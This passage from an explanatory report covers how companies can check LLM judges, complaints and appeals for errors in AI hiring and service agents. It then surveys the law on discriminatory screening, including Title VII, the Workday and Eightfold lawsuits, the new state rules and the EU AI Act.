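In the example, this gives the correct error rate, (21.2% − 20%)/(80% − 20%), or 2%. But if the company believed the false-flag rate was 21%, it would calculate an error rate of only 0.3%. The company therefore needs people to label a sizeable random sample, including answers the judge passed. It also needs to measure the judge's mistakes separately for each group. Otherwise, a judge that wrongly flags more conversations in one dialect would make the agent look biased, or hide a bias that exists.

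Judges can have the same biases as screeners, such as a preference for their own writing or for a certain position in a list. A less obvious problem may have affected the contact-centre study, in which the researchers used Claude 4 Sonnet to check that each edit preserved the meaning of a call, and discarded edits that failed. Claude 4 Sonnet then had the lowest flip rate of the 18 models. It may be the most consistent model, but edits that passed its own check were perhaps also less likely to change its answers.

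A judge model from a different developer is less likely to repeat the agent's mistakes, but models from different developers can still share biases. Judges work best on narrow questions with a definite answer, such as whether the deadline in a reply matches the policy. Reviewers can also use judges to choose which conversations to read first, provided they continue to read some at random.

### Complaints and appeals

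Applicants and customers have information that no monitoring system has. An applicant can see that the parser left out her degree, and a customer knows that he returned the parcel. Complaints can also reveal a kind of error that nobody thought to test for, as they did at Cursor. An appeal can still reverse the harm if the employer responds before filling the vacancy.

People can't complain about an error they don't know of, so the tiny number of complaints in New York City is weak evidence of how well employers' hiring tools worked. Even those who suspect a problem may not succeed in reporting it. According to Timko and Schmidt, state auditors found that the city's enforcement agency handled complaints inconsistently and kept incomplete records.

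Complaint counts are also a poor way to compare groups. Suppose an agent wrongly refuses 100 customers in group A and 200 in group B. If 20% of the refused customers in group A complain and 5% of those in group B do, the company receives 20 complaints from group A and 10 from group B. It may conclude that group A gets worse service, even though the agent made twice as many errors with group B. People who are short of time, unsure of the language or afraid of annoying a future employer are less likely to complain, and some of them belong to the groups an agent serves worst.

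Employers can make appeals more informative by showing applicants the record the parser extracted and the requirement they supposedly failed. A specific reason such as "no experience with databases" gives the applicant something to dispute, unlike "we have decided not to proceed." The reviewer should assess the evidence before seeing the original score. When an appeal succeeds, the employer should search its log for people who were affected by the same mistake but never appealed.

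## What the law requires and who is liable

Applicants whose appeal to the employer fails may turn to a court or a regulator. Discrimination law determines whether a decision was unlawful. Newer laws on automated decisions mostly require employers to notify people, explain results or keep records. Employers are responsible under nearly all of these laws. It is less clear when the software supplier is also responsible, and two US lawsuits may help to settle that.

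### A disparate-impact claim under Title VII

Title VII covers employers with at least 15 employees and forbids discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. A paired test in which a screener marks down one group's names is evidence of disparate treatment. A disparate-impact claim starts from unequal results instead, and Congress wrote its three steps into the statute in 1991:

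1. The applicant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

The screener rejected everyone with a two-year employment gap and so advanced a smaller share of women than of men. To challenge the rule, an applicant would identify it and show that it caused the difference. The employer would then need evidence that the rule is related to the job, such as data showing that people with gaps perform worse. If the employer had such evidence, the applicant could still argue that a short work sample would identify equally good candidates while excluding fewer women.

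The law doesn't adopt any single formal fairness criterion. Unequal selection rates can start a case, but a valid screener may be lawful despite them. Courts have no fixed impact ratio at which an employer loses, and they usually look for a statistically significant gap in selection rates.

A language model may have no separate rule that an applicant can name. Under Title VII, if the applicant shows that the parts of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. A model that turns a résumé into a single score seems to fit that description. If an agent parses, scores and ranks in well-logged steps, those steps may be separable, and the applicant could then have to identify the one that caused the gap between groups.

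Before suing, an applicant must file a charge with the EEOC, usually within 180 or 300 days depending on the state. Someone who doesn't know that software rejected her can easily miss the deadline. If an applicant wins a disparate-impact claim under Title VII, the court can award back pay or order the employer to hire her or change the practice, but it can't award punitive damages or damages for distress.

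Employers also face a legal risk if they respond to a gap between groups by discarding the results. New Haven did this after white firefighters outperformed others on a promotion exam. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated by race, because it lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. But the Court accepted that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity. An employer therefore takes much less legal risk if it tests and corrects a screener before the screener has ranked any real applicants.

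### How age claims differ

The Age Discrimination in Employment Act protects people aged 40 and over. The Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under it in *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), but to defend itself the employer need only show that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. It doesn't have to prove business necessity, and the applicant can't win by identifying a less harmful alternative.

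A screener might favour engineers who have used a recently released programming tool, which fewer older applicants have used. In an age discrimination case, a court might accept this preference as reasonable even if most engineers could learn the tool in a week. Under Title VII, an applicant could use how quickly the tool can be learned to argue for a different requirement.

Courts also disagree about whether job applicants can bring these claims at all. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that the relevant provision protects employees but not applicants. Their rulings don't bind courts in California, where the judge in the Workday case has let applicants' age claims proceed. The dispute matters because the clearest bias Bone and colleagues measured in recent models was against older candidates.

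### How far the federal government has withdrawn

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 in April 2025. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), it directs all agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact law and to review pending investigations, lawsuits and consent judgments that rely on it. *Trump's Executive Order*, a critical analysis by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, describes this as pressure to drop cases and to ask courts to lift orders the government had already won.

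The Justice Department and the EEOC complied and stopped using disparate-impact theory in civil rights cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). In February 2026, EEOC chair Andrea Lucas asked the Justice Department whether the EEOC's reading of Title VII was constitutional. The department's Office of Legal Counsel answered on June 9 in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026).

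The opinion makes every step of a claim harder for the applicant. The applicant must prove that the practice itself caused the gap, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices. The employer only has to show that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. Any alternative must work equally well, taking cost into account, and the employer should win if that is reasonably debatable. On this reading, the employer with the two-year rule would need a plausible reason, such as a concern that skills fade, but would not need data to support it.

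The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion lists high-school graduation requirements among the practices it presumes are job-related. This seems to conflict with the Duke Power case, in which the Supreme Court struck down such a requirement. The office responds that there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power, which had segregated its jobs by race.

Its main practical complaint is the cost of proving validity under the EEOC's guidelines, which list 19 to 34 "essential" items of documentation, depending on the type of study. It also points out that an employer often can't know whether a procedure has an adverse impact without analysing the results by group, which brings race into decisions that would otherwise ignore it. That is a fair description of an outcome audit, but an audit doesn't require the employer to choose anyone by race.

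Former EEOC leaders, including two former chairs, published a rebuttal on July 1, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. They argue that Title VII has always covered practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, whatever the motive, and that the opinion relies heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that no other justice joined. They also call disparate-impact law one of the few legal reasons for employers to check whether automated systems create unjustified barriers. Their textual argument is strong because Congress wrote the three steps into the statute. It is much harder to predict how the current Supreme Court would rule on the constitutional question.

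The EEOC has meanwhile cut back its guidance and data collection. On June 30 it rescinded two documents on voluntary affirmative action, and it has also voted to withdraw its guidance on arrest and conviction records. In July it proposed ending the reports in which employers state the race and sex of their workers (EEOC, 2026). *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (Hsu, 2026) reports that the commission voted 2–1 in December to end the collection. Investigators had used these figures to look for signs of discrimination, although data on a company's workforce do not show which applicants its screener rejected.

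The EEOC will probably withdraw the Uniform Guidelines next, including their four-fifths rule. Its agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal went to the White House for review. Other federal agencies adopted the guidelines jointly with the EEOC in 1978, and the EEOC's withdrawal would not change how those agencies apply them.

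The federal government has almost entirely stopped enforcing disparate impact liability under Title VII, but the law has not changed. Epstein Becker Green notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC, and it expressly does not address age claims. Applicants can still sue under Title VII, and states can enforce their own statutes, some of which go further. However, applicants have lost an agency that could investigate at public expense and demand an employer's records before anyone filed a lawsuit.

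### *Mobley v. Workday*

Workday sells HR software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley sued it in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him by race, age and disability. Four other people over 40 later joined him. They say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and were turned down almost every time without an interview.

Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs, which was an obvious problem for Mobley's case. In January 2024, the court dismissed his original complaint because he had not alleged enough to show that Workday was an employment agency, according to the law firm Proskauer. He then argued that Workday was the employers' agent. ("Agent" here is the legal term for someone who acts for another, not an AI agent.) Federal discrimination law covers an employer's agents as well as the employer.

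The EEOC supported Mobley at the time, arguing in a brief described by Epstein Becker Green that employers had handed Workday control over significant parts of hiring. Judge Rita Lin accepted the agent theory in July 2024, reasoning that Workday could be liable for how it rejected candidates or advanced them to interview if employers had delegated that traditional function to it, as Mobley alleged. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) reports that she let the disparate-impact claim proceed but dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination.

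On this reasoning, the maker of a spreadsheet would not be liable when a recruiter uses it to sort applicants, because the recruiter supplies the criteria and makes the choice. The maker of a screening agent that sets its own weights for experience and education would be most likely to be liable. Many products fall between the two, and their makers can't yet be sure whether they would be liable.

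In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of a group (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). Under the age discrimination act, people must opt in to a collective, whereas members of an ordinary class action are usually included unless they opt out. Preliminary certification mainly lets the plaintiffs notify others who may have the same claim. It is not a finding that the software is biased. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

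Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* concludes that a much-discussed March 2026 order changed little. A June ruling mattered more. Workday had argued that California's discrimination law did not apply when it screened people outside the state for jobs outside the state. Judge Lin disagreed, because Workday had allegedly acted from its California headquarters. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that she also allowed a claim that the software penalises signs of disability or illness, such as employment gaps, to proceed. She dismissed a claim made on behalf of Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

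If other courts follow the June ruling, a vendor headquartered in California may have to meet that state's standards wherever the applicants live. This would partly offset the federal withdrawal, at least for the many software companies based there.

The judge ruled that Workday's bias-testing data was protected by attorney-client privilege, so the company doesn't have to give it to the plaintiffs, according to Law360. This gives companies a reason to run their bias tests through lawyers, but a company that wants to rely on the results in its defence will normally have to disclose them.

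**The November filings.** On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request to represent nationwide classes and asked the court to break up the age collective. It described itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026) sets out its arguments:

- The three disputed features came from two different companies and learned from different data, and each customer chose whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
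- There is no evidence that the software scored or ranked the overwhelming majority of the people who joined the collective.
- Recruiters and managers at each employer decided whom to reject, so a court could judge whether Workday was an agent only job by job.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

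Workday adds that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and at nearly 500 that had not. This is good evidence that many of the rejections had another cause, but much weaker evidence that the features were fair, because most applications end in rejection or silence. A better test would compare older and younger applicants for the same jobs at the 112 employers, but nobody appears to have done that.

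The plaintiffs argue that software used by many employers affected them in a common way and can be judged in one case. They can also argue that applicants shouldn't each have to prove first that the software scored them, because applicants can't see which features an employer has enabled, and only Workday and its customers have that proof. Differences between customers are still a problem for a single trial, because figures pooled across employers can be misleading.

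The hearing is due on March 9, 2027. Mills (2026) explains in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that if Workday wins, the 15,000 people would have to bring separate suits. Few people can afford to do that over a rejected application. Workday also rejects the claims themselves, and said in June that its technology considers only job qualifications and that it tests its products rigorously. No court has yet ruled on whether the software discriminates.

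### The Eightfold case

In January 2026, two job applicants sued the hiring-software company Eightfold in California under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 and a similar state law, neither of which requires them to prove bias. They allege that Eightfold collects information about applicants, some of it from outside their applications, and gives employers a score for how well each person is likely to suit a job.

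The federal act covers more than credit. A "consumer report" can include information on someone's character, reputation or personal characteristics that a company supplies to an employer for a hiring decision. If Eightfold's scores are such reports, an employer would have to tell the applicant in a separate document that it will obtain one, and get written permission. Before rejecting someone because of the report, the employer would have to provide a copy and a summary of the person's rights. Eightfold would have to follow reasonable procedures to make the report as accurate as possible, and investigate if the applicant disputes it.

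These duties would help with the errors that are hardest to notice. If a parser left out an applicant's degree, she could see the mistake before the employer filled the job. Discrimination law gives her no such right, and it would not help her if the parser made this mistake equally often in every group.

Eightfold denies that it scrapes social media and says it uses data that candidates have chosen to share or that its customers provide. The denial matters legally because the act applies to companies that assemble or evaluate information about people to supply reports to others. In 2019, the federal appeals court for the western states held that the mortgage company Fannie Mae did not become a reporting agency by licensing software that lenders used to evaluate borrowers. Eightfold can argue that it likewise supplies a tool and that the employer does the evaluating.

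The plaintiffs' best reply is that a product that adds outside data and makes its own prediction does more than that. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau supported a broad reading in October 2024, advising that algorithmic scores of workers could be consumer reports, but it withdrew that guidance in 2025. The statute allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person for wilful violations, even without proof of financial loss, so a broad ruling could be very expensive for vendors that have scored millions of applicants.

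### Colorado and California

New rules in both states apply from January 1, 2027. They cover many of the same decisions, including hiring, but differ in how much a system must influence a decision for the rules to apply. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares them in *A view from DC*.

Colorado's SB 26-189 covers a system that "materially influences" a decision. Its output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, but a person can still make the final choice. California's privacy rules cover a system only if it replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must meet all three parts of a test:

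- They know how to interpret and use the system's output.
- They review and analyse the output and any other relevant information.
- They have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis.

Suppose an AI screening tool ranks 400 applicants, and a recruiter reads the top 60 applications and chooses ten. Colorado's law would cover the whole process, because the ranking affects who gets an interview. California's rules may not cover the decisions about the 60, because the recruiter reviewed them. They should cover the other 340, who were rejected without anyone reading their applications, unless the employer can persuade a regulator that looking over the ranked list counts as a review.

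California's test is stricter than just requiring a person to approve each result, but passing it doesn't show that the review works. Most participants in the experiment by Wilson, Sim and colleagues could have met it, yet they followed a moderately biased AI almost completely. Colorado's threshold fits this evidence better.

California's rules apply only to companies with annual revenue above about $28 million, personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. Colorado's rules have no size limit and cover non-profit organisations.

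The two states also give applicants different rights. A Colorado employer can post a prominent public notice to meet its duty to notify people in advance. After an adverse decision, it must explain in plain language what role the system played and how the applicant can exercise her rights. She can have inaccurate personal data corrected, such as a record that omits her degree, but she can't use this right to change an opinion, a prediction or a score.

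In California, a business must give notice before or when it collects the information, and the notice must explain how the system works and what happens to people who opt out. Applicants can also ask what the system's output was and how the business used it. The business must let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person who can overturn it.

In hiring, an employer need not offer the opt-out if it uses the system solely to assess ability to do the job, and the system works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. An employer that relies on this exception without having tested its screener will struggle to defend itself if the regulator asks for evidence. Applicants can't enforce these privacy rules in court themselves and must rely on the state's privacy agency and attorney general.

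### State discrimination laws

Three other sets of state rules are closer to discrimination law. California's civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, cover automated systems that make employment decisions or help people make them. They don't require employers to test for bias, but a court judging a claim can consider whether and how well they did. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. The rules also define an employer's agent to include someone who performs functions such as screening on its behalf, which strengthens the legal theory behind the Workday case.

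Since January 2026, Illinois HB 3773 has forbidden employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal. It also forbids them to use ZIP codes, the only proxy it names, in place of a protected trait. Employers must give notice that they use AI for these decisions. The law contains no express business-necessity defence, so it is unclear how far a job-related reason would protect an employer.

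Since October 2026, Connecticut's SB 5 has barred employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. Mills calls this the strictest such provision in any state. It may change less than that suggests, because employers could rarely escape liability by blaming their software even before the law. The duty to give notices begins in October 2027.

| Law | Main requirement | Applies from | Who answers |
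|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Notice, explanation, correction of data | January 2027 | Organisation using the system |
| California privacy rules | Notice, access, opt-out or human appeal | January 2027 | Business above a size threshold |
| California civil rights rules | No unlawful discrimination; four years of records | October 2025 | Employer and its agents |
| Illinois HB 3773 | No discriminatory effect; notice | January 2026 | Employer |
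| Connecticut SB 5 | AI is no defence; notice later | October 2026 and October 2027 | Employer |

Unlike New York City's Local Law 144, none of these laws requires a published bias audit. A company that hires nationwide could meet most of them with one process, in which it tells applicants about the system, keeps the system's records, tests it before use and gives a human reviewer time to reconsider rejections.

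### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act classifies most AI for recruitment and staff management as high-risk. This includes systems that filter applications, evaluate candidates, influence promotion or dismissal, assign tasks by personal traits, or monitor and evaluate performance. Some systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task are exempt, but not if they profile people. A vendor therefore can't avoid the rules for a résumé screener that profiles applicants by describing it as preparation for a recruiter's decision.

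The duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027. They will apply to a system put on the market before then only if its design changes significantly afterwards, with separate rules for public authorities. This gives vendors an incentive to release products before the deadline, although frequent model updates may soon bring those products under the law.

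The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must manage risks, examine the training and test data for bias, document the system, build in logging, and design the system so that it lets people oversee it and helps them stay aware of automation bias. For employment systems, the provider normally checks its own compliance without an outside auditor.

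The employer, as deployer, must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. It must tell applicants when it uses the system on them, and tell employees and their representatives before introducing one at work. People can ask for an explanation of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. Most private employers don't have to do the separate assessment of effects on fundamental rights that public bodies must do.

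An employer can also become a provider without intending to. If it sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank résumés, it has given the system a high-risk purpose and takes on the provider's duties. Fines for breaching either set of duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies.

The AI Act sets no impact ratio or other threshold for fairness, so the standard comes from EU equality law. Under that law, a neutral practice that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove it. Applicants can already bring such claims, despite the delay to the AI Act.

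Existing data-protection law also generally restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled against the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, holding that producing a score can itself be such a decision if another company draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. A hiring vendor whose customers reject nearly everyone with a low score could face the same argument. This resembles the agent theory in the Workday case, under which a vendor can also be responsible for a decision that its customer formally made.

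### Customers

Most of these employment rules don't help customers whom a service agent treats badly. A company can be liable for false information its chatbot gives a customer, as the Canadian case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* showed, but that case didn't concern unequal service. In the US, the main federal law against racial discrimination in contracts requires proof of intent. A shopper who got worse answers because an assistant handled African American English badly would probably lose a claim under that law, since nobody intended the fault.

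A customer in the EU has a better chance, because the ban on indirect discrimination by racial or ethnic origin extends to goods and services. She would still have to show that the agent put her ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, which she can't do from one conversation. Since August 2026, the AI Act has required chatbots to make clear that they are AI unless this is obvious, so she should at least know whether an AI answered her.
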